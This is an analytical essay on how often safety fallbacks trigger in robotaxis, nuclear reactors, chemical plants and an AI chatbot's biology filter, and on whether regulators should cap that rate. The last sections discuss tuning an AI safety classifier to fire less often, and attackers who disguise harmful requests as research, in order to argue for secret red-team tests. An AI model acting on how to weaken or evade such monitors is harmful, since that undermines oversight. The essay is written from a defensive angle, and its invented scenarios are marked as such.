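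Of these quantities, *k* is especially hard to measure. A car that brakes unnecessarily may be hit from behind. Uber's self-driving test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and 25 of them were rear-end collisions, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). But drivers also run into cars that brake for good reason, so only some of these collisions would count towards *k*.

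A safeguard prevents *hd*(1 − *q*) accidents and causes *bfk*, so it makes the system safer only if the first number is larger. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) has a similar measure, the safety gain, which compares the system with and without its monitor and can be negative. A separate measure, the availability cost, covers the loss of useful operation.

### A busy fallback and a quiet one

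The two systems below are invented. System A has the worse policy and many false triggers, but a very good monitor and fallback.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous situations (*h*) | 1 per 1,000 miles | 1 per 10,000 miles |
| Share the monitor detects (*d*) | 99.9% | 90% |
| Fallback failures (*q*) | 0.1% | 1% |
| False triggers (*bf*) | 1 per 100 miles | None |
| Harm per false trigger (*k*) | 1 in a million | Not applicable |
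| **Miles per trigger** | **91** | **11,000** |
| Accidents per 10 million miles: missed hazards | 10 | 100 |
| Accidents per 10 million miles: failed fallbacks | 10 | 9 |
| Accidents per 10 million miles: false triggers | 0.1 | 0 |
| **Miles per accident** | **500,000** | **92,000** |

System A triggers its fallback about 120 times as often as system B but has less than a fifth as many accidents. Most of B's accidents come from hazards that its monitor never detected. If the monitor detected 99% of hazards instead of 90%, B would trigger its fallback 10% more often and have 82% fewer accidents.

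The comparison depends heavily on *q*. If A's fallback failed 1% of the time, as B's does, A would have an accident about every 91,000 miles and would be very slightly worse than B. At 5%, it would have one about every 20,000 miles. Changing *q* would not change A's trigger rate. A would also be worse than B if about one false trigger in 1,100 caused an accident.

Frequent triggers make *q* easier to measure. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that *q* is below 0.1% takes 3,000 correct triggers without a failure. System A would produce that many in about 3 million miles, and system B in about 33 million. Engineers can collect them in fewer miles by staging hazards, as the US Air Force did when it tested its automatic pull-up system.

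### Low and high demand in IEC 61508

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard IEC 61508 covers *functional safety*, meaning safety that depends on electronic equipment responding correctly. It uses the term *demand* for each time the equipment has to respond. The IEC data dictionary entry *mode of operation (SIL)* defines low demand as demands that occur no more than once a year and no more than twice as often as proof tests, which are deliberate checks for hidden faults. Anything more frequent is high demand or continuous operation.

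The standard grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4, the strictest. For functions in low demand, the grade depends on the average probability of failure on demand, and level 2 allows between one failure in 1,000 demands and one in 100. For those in high demand, the grade depends on dangerous failures per hour, and level 2 allows between one in 10 million hours and one in a million.

The standard's probability of failure covers everything from the sensor to the valve or brake, so it includes missed hazards as well as failed fallbacks. It would be about 0.2% for system A, which is within level 2, and 10.9% for system B, which is too high even for level 1. But at 30 mph, system A meets a hazard every 33 hours, which is high demand. One failure in 500 demands may be tolerable if demands come once a decade, but not if they come every few days. System A would have about six dangerous failures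 per 100,000 hours, six times the limit for level 1.

Frequent demands also cause a problem with the arithmetic. *How to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs) classified as high-demand mode* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) gives the example of a safety valve that opens when pressure builds up in a plant's gas flare. At the paper's hypothetical failure rates, the sensor, control unit and valve together develop a hidden dangerous fault about once in 28 years. With yearly testing and repair, a fault stays hidden for half a year on average, so the chance that the system is broken when a demand occurs is about 0.5 ÷ 28, or 1.8%.

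Multiplying this probability by the demand rate gives a sensible accident rate when demands are rare. With a demand every hour, it gives an accident every 2.3 days, which cannot be right for equipment that breaks once in 28 years. The first demand after a fault causes an accident and reveals the fault. If someone then repairs it, the equipment cannot cause more accidents than it has faults. Analog Devices' *Why 'Hazardous Event Rate' Matters* gives a formula that includes this limit:

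$$\text{accident rate} = \lambda\left(1 - e^{-DT/2}\right)$$

Here *λ* is the rate of hidden dangerous faults, *D* is the demand rate and *T* is the time between tests. For the flare valve with yearly tests, the two methods compare as follows.

| Demands | Multiplication: one accident every | Formula with the limit: one accident every |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 years | 557 years | 571 years |
| 1 a year | 56 years | 71 years |
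| 20 a year | 2.8 years | 28 years |
| 1 an hour | 2.3 days | 28 years |

The limit applies only to faults that persist until someone repairs them. A safety driver's attention may lapse for four seconds and then return, so each demand has its own risk of failure. For fallbacks like this, multiplying by *q* works at any demand rate, as long as *q* stays the same.

False triggers have a benefit for equipment that can break and stay broken, because they test the fallback. About ten out of 11 of system A's triggers are false, so if its emergency brake stopped working, a false trigger would usually expose the fault before a real hazard did, provided someone noticed that the car had not braked. Lundteigen and colleagues recommend counting successful responses to real demands as part of the testing. Under the multiplication method, their flare valve needs 3.6 tests a year with two demands a year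 and 36 tests with 20 demands, and testing that often would add wear.

### Drivers who seldom have to act

For a human fallback, *q* probably rises as triggers become rarer. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on operators of automated industrial plants, explains why. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for something that rarely happens. Their manual skills also fade without practice, yet they have to take over when something has gone wrong and the task is harder than usual. They may need time to work out what the process is doing. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

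At 30 mph, system B's driver would have to act about once in 370 hours, or nine working weeks. System A's driver would have to act every three hours, which gives much more practice but is still six times Bainbridge's half-hour limit. Most of A's triggers would also be false, which might teach the driver to distrust the system. Bainbridge advises against artificially increasing the failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would then trust the system less. She suggests instead a short period of manual control in each shift, or practice on a simulator.

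*Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that takeover times were about 65% shorter when an alert told drivers to take over. They were also about 11% shorter in heavy traffic than on an empty road, probably because drivers were paying more attention. But faster takeovers were associated with harder braking and steering, so a faster takeover isn't necessarily safer. Participants in an experiment may also expect to be tested, unlike someone who has been on the job for weeks without incident.

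The fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 shows how a human fallback can fail. A test car travelling at about 45 mph detected Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before hitting her. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movements. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

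Even then, the car didn't brake hard, because Uber had programmed it to suppress emergency braking for one second. The engineers worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. In terms of the formula, they reduced the harm from false triggers by relying more on the safety driver. No alert sounded during that second. The driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She had been looking down for most of the last six seconds and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

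The NTSB found that she had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. If a third of system A's correct triggers failed because of an inattentive driver, the system would have an accident about every 3,000 miles. The chance of failure would be lower than the share of time spent looking down, since many glances are short.

The driver had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. The crash is only partial evidence of this effect, because she had chosen to watch a show. She had also taken over 19 minutes earlier, three seconds after the car alerted her that it was handing back control, but this recent trigger did not keep her attentive.

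Uber had also removed a safeguard about five months before the crash, when it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Supervisors seldom reviewed the in-car video, which could have shown drivers using their phones. When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put two operators in each car again and added a camera system that alerts drivers who look away for several seconds.

### When many cars need help at once

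Remote operators can also become less reliable when too many cars need them at the same time. Suppose 1,000 cars share 12 operators, each car needs urgent help once every ten hours, and each request takes three minutes. The operators would then receive 100 requests an hour, which would keep five of them busy on average.

Hickert, Li and Wu (2021), in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, study remote supervisors who take control when a car is merging onto a motorway. They use a formula from telephone engineering, Erlang B, for the chance that every supervisor is busy:

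$$P = \frac{a^n/n!}{\sum_{i=0}^{n} a^i/i!}$$

Here *n* is the number of operators, and *a* is the average number who would be busy if there were always enough operators. Hickert and colleagues treat a request as dangerous if no operator is free, because a merging car cannot wait. Under the same assumption, the invented fleet's unanswered requests add directly to *q*.

| Requests per hour | Operators needed on average | Requests that find nobody free |
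|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0.3% |
| 200 | 10 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 77% |

If requests double, the chance of failure rises about 35-fold, even though operators still outnumber what the average load requires. Rare surges can therefore cause most of the failures. If requests rose to 1,000 in one hour out of every 1,000 and stayed at 100 otherwise, that hour would account for about 1% of requests but more than two-thirds of the unanswered ones. A company that measured *q* only on ordinary days would miss the effect of these surges.

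Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, estimates that 19,072 operators working in shifts could handle all requests for help if all driving in the United States were automated and each car needed five minutes of help once in 397 hours. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at any moment. If an emergency made all of them request help at once, they would need nearly eight times that national workforce.

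Erlang B assumes that requests arrive independently, which is least realistic in a storm or a power cut. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) develops staffing methods for requests that arrive in large batches. Each batch comes from one uncertain car, which sends several possible future situations to different operators. The staffing problem is similar when one event affects many cars.

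For today's robotaxis, an unanswered request is more likely to leave a car blocking the road, as in the San Francisco power cut, than to cause a crash. Adding operators can reduce that risk, but Hickert and colleagues found that preventing requests can be much more effective. In their analysis, automated cars that make room for each other need far less supervision than those that do not.

### When policy and fallback fail together

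Even an automatic fallback with a low *q* in tests may fail more often in real emergencies, because the cause of the hazard can also disable the fallback. A failed power supply might stop both the main computer and the emergency brake. Suppose that 1% of system A's hazards have such a cause, and that its fallback fails in 0.1% of the rest. Its overall *q* would then be about 1.1%, and it would have an accident every 83,000 miles, making it worse than system B.

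Part 6 of IEC 61508 (2010) includes a method for estimating the effect of shared hardware faults. A new edition is due in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, and Genorma's *IEC 61508-2 ED3* lists new requirements on common cause failures among the edition's changes. Software failures can also share a cause, as when the Cruise car misread a collision and then pulled over.

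A separate safeguard with its own sensors makes shared failures less likely. Uber's test car had Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. In simulations by Volvo that assumed ideal sensors, its system avoided the Tempe collision in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car below 10 mph in the other three. Uber later changed its radar frequency so both systems could run together.

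But separate sensors don't make the two parts fully independent. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested five successive versions of a learned driving policy in simulation. They paired each version with the same emergency braking system, which used a laser sensor that the policy did not use. They replayed every crash to see whether the braking system would have prevented it.

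With extra vehicles on the road and the braking system off, the fifth version of the policy crashed 26% less often per kilometre than the second. With the braking system on, it crashed 18% more often than the second. The policy had learned to avoid many of the hazards that the braking system could handle, so a larger share of the remaining hazards were too difficult for the braking system, and the share of crashes it prevented fell from 75% to 60%.

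Without a fallback, the simulated cars crashed every few kilometres, far more often than real cars, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The fifth version with the braking system still crashed less often than the first, so the updates did not make the car less safe overall. But the experiment shows that engineers cannot safely measure *d* and *q* with one version of the policy and reuse them for the next. Across all the traffic conditions, doing so would have underestimated the fifth version's crash rate by 39%. Terrosi and colleagues recommend testing the policy and its safeguard together after every change to the policy.

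## Whether frequent triggering should block deployment

A regulator can usually measure a system's trigger rate long before its accident rate, so it may want to make a maximum trigger rate a condition for a permit. Nuclear and chemical plants have long experience with trigger rates, and their regulators and industry bodies mostly treat a high rate as a reason to examine a plant more closely rather than close it.

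### Emergency shutdowns of nuclear reactors

A *scram* is the rapid shutdown of a nuclear reactor. The protection system can start one automatically, and an operator can start one by hand. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counts each reactor's unplanned scrams over four quarters and divides them by the hours in which the reactor was critical, meaning that it was sustaining a chain reaction:

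$$\text{indicator} = \frac{\text{unplanned scrams}}{\text{critical hours}} \times 7{,}000$$

A year of operation at 80% of capacity is about 7,000 hours, so the indicator is roughly a yearly rate. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) gives the thresholds, and the NRC's manual chapter *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (14 May 2026) sets out the responses.

| Scrams per 7,000 hours | Colour | Response if the plant has no other problems |
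|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | Green | Normal inspections |
| Over 3 | White | The plant analyses the causes and the NRC makes an extra inspection |
| Over 6 | Yellow | A broader inspection, which also asks whether the plant's safety culture contributed |
| Over 25 | Red | An outside review of safety culture, a meeting with the commissioners, and possible orders up to a shutdown |

A reactor in the red band scrams at least once every 12 days of operation, but this does not automatically close it. The NRC has to order a shutdown only when it judges a plant's performance unacceptable, based on evidence such as repeated serious violations rather than a set number of scrams. The NRC's response is also latched, like some of the fallbacks described earlier. Even if the indicator returns to green before the extra inspection, the plant stays in the stricter category until it satisfies the inspectors.

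The NRC set the white threshold so that about 95% of plants would fall below it. For yellow and red, it used risk models of individual plants to find how many scrams would raise the yearly chance of core damage by 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. These figures imply that each extra scram carries very roughly a 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 600,000 chance of core damage. The NRC can tolerate a fair number of scrams because it has an estimate of the risk from each one. No comparable public estimate appears to exist for a robotaxi's stops or a drone's early returns.

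Chance alone moves plants across the white threshold. If scrams follow a Poisson distribution, a reactor that averages two per 7,000 hours will exceed three in about 14% of years, and one that averages four will stay at three or below in about 43% of years. Those error rates are acceptable when the consequence is an extra inspection, but they would make the threshold a poor basis for closing a plant.

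The problem is worse when a system has few operating hours. The Callaway reactor in Missouri moved to closer oversight in 2021 after three unplanned scrams and unusually few operating hours the year before, according to GlobalSpec. Three scrams in 7,000 hours would have given a value of exactly 3.0, which is still green, but three in 6,000 hours give 3.5. When the NRC tried out a variant of the indicator in 2000, it calculated no value for reactors with fewer than 2,400 critical hours, because a single shutdown could then cross the threshold. Any limit for autonomous systems would need a similar minimum number of operating hours.

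The indicator was still in force in 2026, during a wider reduction in nuclear oversight. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, reported to the commissioners that reactors had scrammed about half as often per year since 2020 as in the programme's first five years. The paper used this decline to support changes that would cut direct inspection hours by 38%. It also cited a fall of about 60% in accident precursors, higher-risk events that the NRC assesses separately, which was sensible because a trigger rate can fall for reasons other than improved safety.

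The nuclear industry now wants to drop a related indicator, which counts scrams with complications such as a loss of the main water supply to the reactor's cooling system. Writing for the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, Riti (2026) argues in *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* that the main indicator already includes these scrams and that the NRC follows up every unplanned scram anyway. Both points are correct, but the main indicator counts routine and dangerous scrams equally. Benney (2026), in *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting*, records that the NRC acknowledged the proposal in April and was reviewing its indicators only case by case.

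### Demands on safety systems in chemical plants

Oil refineries and chemical plants count how often a relief valve opens or an automatic shutdown acts, and they call each occasion a demand on a safety system. The American Petroleum Institute (API) standard for these counts, RP 754, has four tiers. Tiers 1 and 2 cover releases of material. Demands belong to Tier 3, which Keim, testifying for the institute, described as events that moved towards harm before a barrier stopped them. API (2026) announced a fourth edition of the standard on 6 August.

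The third edition of API's *Recommended Practice 754* describes Tier 1 and 2 figures as suitable for national public reporting, and Tier 3 and 4 figures as meant for use inside each plant. A 2022 guide from CCPS, the American chemical engineers' centre for process safety, says that Tier 3 counts are too specific to a site for comparisons between companies. The guide treats a large or rising count as a warning to investigate and sets no maximum.

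Two details of the guide would transfer well to autonomous systems. It counts demands that the safety system met separately from those it did not, and both counts are needed to estimate *q*, the fallback's probability of failure on demand. It also counts the discovery of a disabled safeguard as a near miss, so a plant that switches off an interlock to reduce its number of demands risks adding to the count in the same tier.

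The guide warns that an increase in reports is not always bad news. When a company starts a near-miss programme, an early increase is a sign that staff have become better at noticing and reporting problems. A strict limit would penalise the company for reporting honestly.

Road regulators have also moved towards reporting, for example in the UN rules adopted in June. The California DMV's instructions for its 2026 rules set no maximum rate for any of the events that companies must report.

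### Whether the fallback will still be there

Most systems in the earlier sections keep their fallback after deployment, such as a factory robot's scanner or a chatbot's weaker model. But deploying a test car as a robotaxi means removing the safety driver, so the test car's takeover rate describes a fallback that the robotaxi won't have.

Consumer Watchdog's spokesman Justin Kloczko said Californians should not be "guinea pigs", and the strongest ground for the group's objection to Nuro is how often a large fleet would need help. Nuro's test cars averaged 646 miles between disengagements in the last full year, and the group says Uber announced 20,000 robotaxis using Nuro's technology. If each of those cars drove 100 miles a day at the same disengagement rate, the fleet would meet about 3,100 situations a day in which a test driver would have taken over.

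The number of these that would end in a collision depends on how many takeovers were necessary. If 19% were, as in Google's simulations of its first safety-related takeovers, there would be almost 600 collisions a day. At 0.1%, the upper limit for all of Waymo's disengagements around Phoenix in 2019, there would be about three. The 0.1% figure is probably too low for Nuro, because Waymo's count included routine switches, while the 19% figure comes from software that was more than a decade old by 2026. Driverless cars can also stop or ask for help, which would prevent some of the collisions.

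A range of three to 600 is too wide to be useful for a permit decision. A regulator could narrow it by requiring Nuro to replay its 244 disengagements in simulation and show the results to an independent reviewer. At this stage, a limit makes sense only for takeovers that prevented a collision, since each one is a rough sign that the vehicle would have crashed without the driver.

Consumer Watchdog also objects that Nuro has driven too few test miles, citing the RAND Corporation's estimate of the distance needed to prove safety. Taken literally, that standard would have kept every company off the road, but Nuro's low mileage still matters. If a type of crash happens once in a million miles, Nuro would expect only 0.16 of them in 157,561 miles. Having no such crashes would therefore be almost no evidence of safety, so the disengagements are the best evidence available.

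### When the fallback stays

Even if the fallback stays in place, it could fail each time it triggers. The report on remote assistance from Markey's office raises this concern throughout. The office wants companies to meet "clear safety benchmarks" before they expand further, and thinks driverless cars need much stricter safeguards for remote assistance than cars with a person at the wheel. It asks how often cars need remote help, but doesn't say what rate would be too high.

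Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, does not call for a limit either in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*. He argues that a remote agent who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving. He asks whether the car and the agent together are acceptably safe, not whether the car uses help.

On that view, the rate matters because it determines how often a human error can affect a vehicle's driving. If a fleet drives 4 million miles a week, its agents answer one request per 100 miles, and one answer in 10,000 is wrong, there are four wrong answers a week. At one answered request every 2.8 miles, the upper limit calculated earlier for Waymo, there would be about 140. Most would be harmless, but the school bus case in Austin shows that some would not be.

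A limit can also be useful while *q* is uncertain. Suppose a regulator will accept one failed fallback per million miles. After 300 correct triggers without a failure, the rule of three puts *q* below 1%, so the regulator could allow one trigger per 10,000 miles. After 3,000 without a failure, it could allow one per 1,000 miles. A company could collect some of this evidence by staging hazards on a test track.

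Frequent correct triggers are also a sign of missed hazards. A monitor that detects 90% of hazards misses one for every nine correct triggers. This supports the chemical industry's practice of investigating a demand on a safety system even when the system worked perfectly.

Neither argument justifies a single maximum for the raw rate. Such a limit would probably have blocked the safer of the two hypothetical systems compared earlier, because that system triggered its fallback far more often. To tell which kind of system it has, the regulator needs to know *d* and *q*, or at least have cautious estimates of them.

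Companies also argue that many triggers cause little disruption, as Waymo in effect did about its help requests. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology filter because waiting for a better one would have delayed the model for everyone, including people who never ask about biology.

A company has more reason to reduce false triggers when they harm its customers than when they harm other people. A customer who gets a worse answer from a chatbot can complain or go to a competitor. People in an ambulance behind a stalled robotaxi have no such choice, and the company loses little from their delay. The case for regulating the trigger rate is therefore stronger for robotaxis, even if each trigger looks minor in the company's records.

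### How a limit can backfire

A limit on how often a fallback may trigger puts pressure on whoever decides when to trigger it. According to the NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000), nuclear companies warned that counting manual scrams could make operators hesitate in an emergency when they should shut down the reactor.

In response to the warning, the NRC tested a replacement indicator at 21 reactors for six months. The replacement counted any unplanned shutdown completed within 15 minutes, whatever method the operators used, so it did not single out manual scrams. The NRC concluded that the replacement would probably miss some scrams that the existing indicator caught, and that fixing this would make the replacement more complicated, and it continued to count manual scrams.

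That decision is easier to defend for a reactor than it would be for a test car. A scram stops a power station, and federal rules separately require the company to report it, whereas a safety driver's takeover lasts a few seconds and doesn't have to be disclosed outside the company. The driver also has to decide instantly, which is why disengagement rates worried Urmson.

The trigger rate of an automatic monitor is even easier to lower, since an engineer can raise the threshold in minutes. A developer required to limit fallbacks to 5% of sessions could comply the same day by making its classifier less sensitive. The classifier would then miss more hazards, but the lower published rate would look like an improvement.

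A regulator can counter this by pairing any limit with a test of the monitor. It could stage hazards for a car, or run a fixed set of harmful requests through a filter, and withdraw permission to deploy if the share of hazards or requests detected fell. This works only if the developer cannot tune the monitor to the test, so some test cases have to stay secret.

Regulators can give trigger rates less weight when a fleet is large enough to produce good crash data. If a type of crash happens once every million miles, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would have 96 of them in about 24 weeks, enough to measure their rate to within 20%. Nuro would need about 600 years to record that many at its latest test mileage. Trigger rates are therefore most useful for small fleets and new software.

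Waiting for accidents means people get hurt before the figures are precise. It also fails for very rare disasters, because a year without a catastrophe is almost equally likely whether the yearly chance was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

### A test car with a tired driver

Suppose a company's safety drivers work eight-hour shifts. Over a month, they take control 60 times in the first half of their shifts and 36 times in the second half, with the same software, similar roads and the same distance driven. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large only about 2% of the time.

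The drivers probably become slower to take over in the afternoon, since the software is unlikely to improve partway through each day. They may be making fewer needless takeovers, or they may be missing hazards. A maximum takeover rate would be easier to meet in the second half of the shift, which could well be the more dangerous half.

Besides the rate, the company or its regulator needs:

- replays of the takeovers, to find out how many prevented harm
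- a sample of driving without takeovers from early and late in the shift, searched for near misses
- hours worked, and camera records of how long drivers look away from the road
- reaction times to staged hazards at the end of a shift

A trend test fits best here because it compares takeovers across hours of the shift, or between software versions, while everything else stays as similar as possible. If takeovers fall from 30 to 15 over equal distances, the probability of a difference at least that large would be about 4% if the underlying rate had not changed. At their latest rates, Nuro would need to drive roughly 19,000 miles to record 30 disengagements, and Waymo about 580,000.

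Hard limits are still useful, but on the driver's shift length and time spent looking away. The Tempe crash showed that a driver who took over recently may not be paying attention. The limit on necessary takeovers discussed above becomes relevant when the company wants to remove the driver.

### A robotaxi that stops in traffic

A stopped robotaxi rarely injures its passengers, but it delays the people behind it. The number of stops per mile is a weak measure of that delay. Suppose fleet A blocks a lane once per 1,000 miles for 3 minutes, and fleet B does so once per 5,000 miles for 40 minutes. Fleet B stops a fifth as often but blocks lanes for 8 minutes per 1,000 miles, compared with fleet A's 3.

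A rate per mile also doesn't reflect the size of the fleet. At one blocked lane per 10,000 miles, a fleet that drives 100,000 miles a day in a city blocks a lane ten times a day. If the fleet grows tenfold and the rate stays the same, that becomes 100 times a day on the same streets.

A city deciding whether to allow more robotaxis would therefore need to know:

- how long each stop lasted, and in which street
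- whether the car blocked an ambulance, a fire engine or public transport
- how many cars were stuck at the same time
- how quickly staff answered emergency workers and moved the car
- whether the count includes cars waiting for a remote agent

Mandatory public disclosure should come first, because companies have treated much of this information as confidential. The events happen on public streets and last for minutes, so emergency workers and residents can notice if a company fails to report many of them.

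The same visibility makes a limit more workable here than for safety drivers. It would be better to limit the total minutes that stopped cars block lanes in a city each month than the number of stops. The NRC's graded responses are a good model for enforcing the limit. A fleet above the lower threshold would have to explain the causes and accept an inspection, and one far above it could lose permission to add cars. But the NRC could work out a normal range from about a hundred reactors, whereas a city has at most a few robotaxi companies, so it would have to base the thresholds on how much disruption it can tolerate.

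A monthly limit on stops would push companies to keep cars moving. Some cars might then cross junctions where they would otherwise have waited, so the city should check crashes and traffic violations as well as stops.

Mass failures need a separate rule because a yearly total can make them look like a moderately bad year. Suppose a fleet normally has ten long stops a day, or 3,650 a year. A power cut like San Francisco's, with 1,593 stops in one evening, would raise the yearly total by only 44%. Before a company expands, a regulator could require it to simulate a citywide loss of traffic lights and show that its agents can keep up.

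### A chatbot that hands over to a weaker model

When a filter passes a request to a weaker model, a false trigger costs far less than a missed hazard could. Suppose a filter triggers falsely a million times a day and wastes 10 cents' worth of a user's time each time, for a total of $100,000 a day. If the filter guards against a disaster that would cost $100 billion, it pays for itself by lowering the chance of that disaster by one in a million each day, or about 1 in 2,700 a year.

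These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real probability. But they show why Anthropic's choice at launch was defensible and why a limit on the trigger rate would be risky. The easiest way for a developer to meet such a limit would be to loosen the filter on ambiguous requests. Anthropic says that people planning harm can make dangerous work look like ordinary research, so loosening the filter there could let through some of the requests that are most important to block.

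The same reasoning could justify almost any amount of blocking, since a large enough imagined disaster outweighs every inconvenience. Anthropic also judged the trade-off itself, and it had a commercial interest in launching early. It says it checked that the much narrower filter it introduced in August still generally triggers on harmful content. If that filter also worked against determined attackers, most of the earlier blocking had added little protection, though the company needed the extra weeks of work to build it.

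An average rate would also hide how much of the cost falls on a few users, such as biologists. Someone judging the filter would want several other figures:

- the trigger rate for each subject and product, and the share of triggers that were false
- how much worse the weaker model's answers are on the blocked requests
- how often people paid to attack the system get past the filter
- how much harm the weaker model could itself help to cause
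- whether vetted professionals can get access with fewer restrictions

Requiring developers to disclose these figures would be better than setting a limit on them. Developers could publish the figures for each version of the filter without revealing the wording of successful attacks. Repeating a fixed set of harmless questions over time would show whether doctors and students were getting more answers, as long as an outside tester ran a secret set of harmful questions at the same time.

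A regulator that wants a firm condition for release should base it on missed hazards. It could require that expert attackers fail to get seriously harmful help in a set number of attempts, and that the developer repeat the test after every change to the model or the filter. Passing would not rule out an attack that nobody had thought of, but a developer could not pass just by making its filter fire less often.
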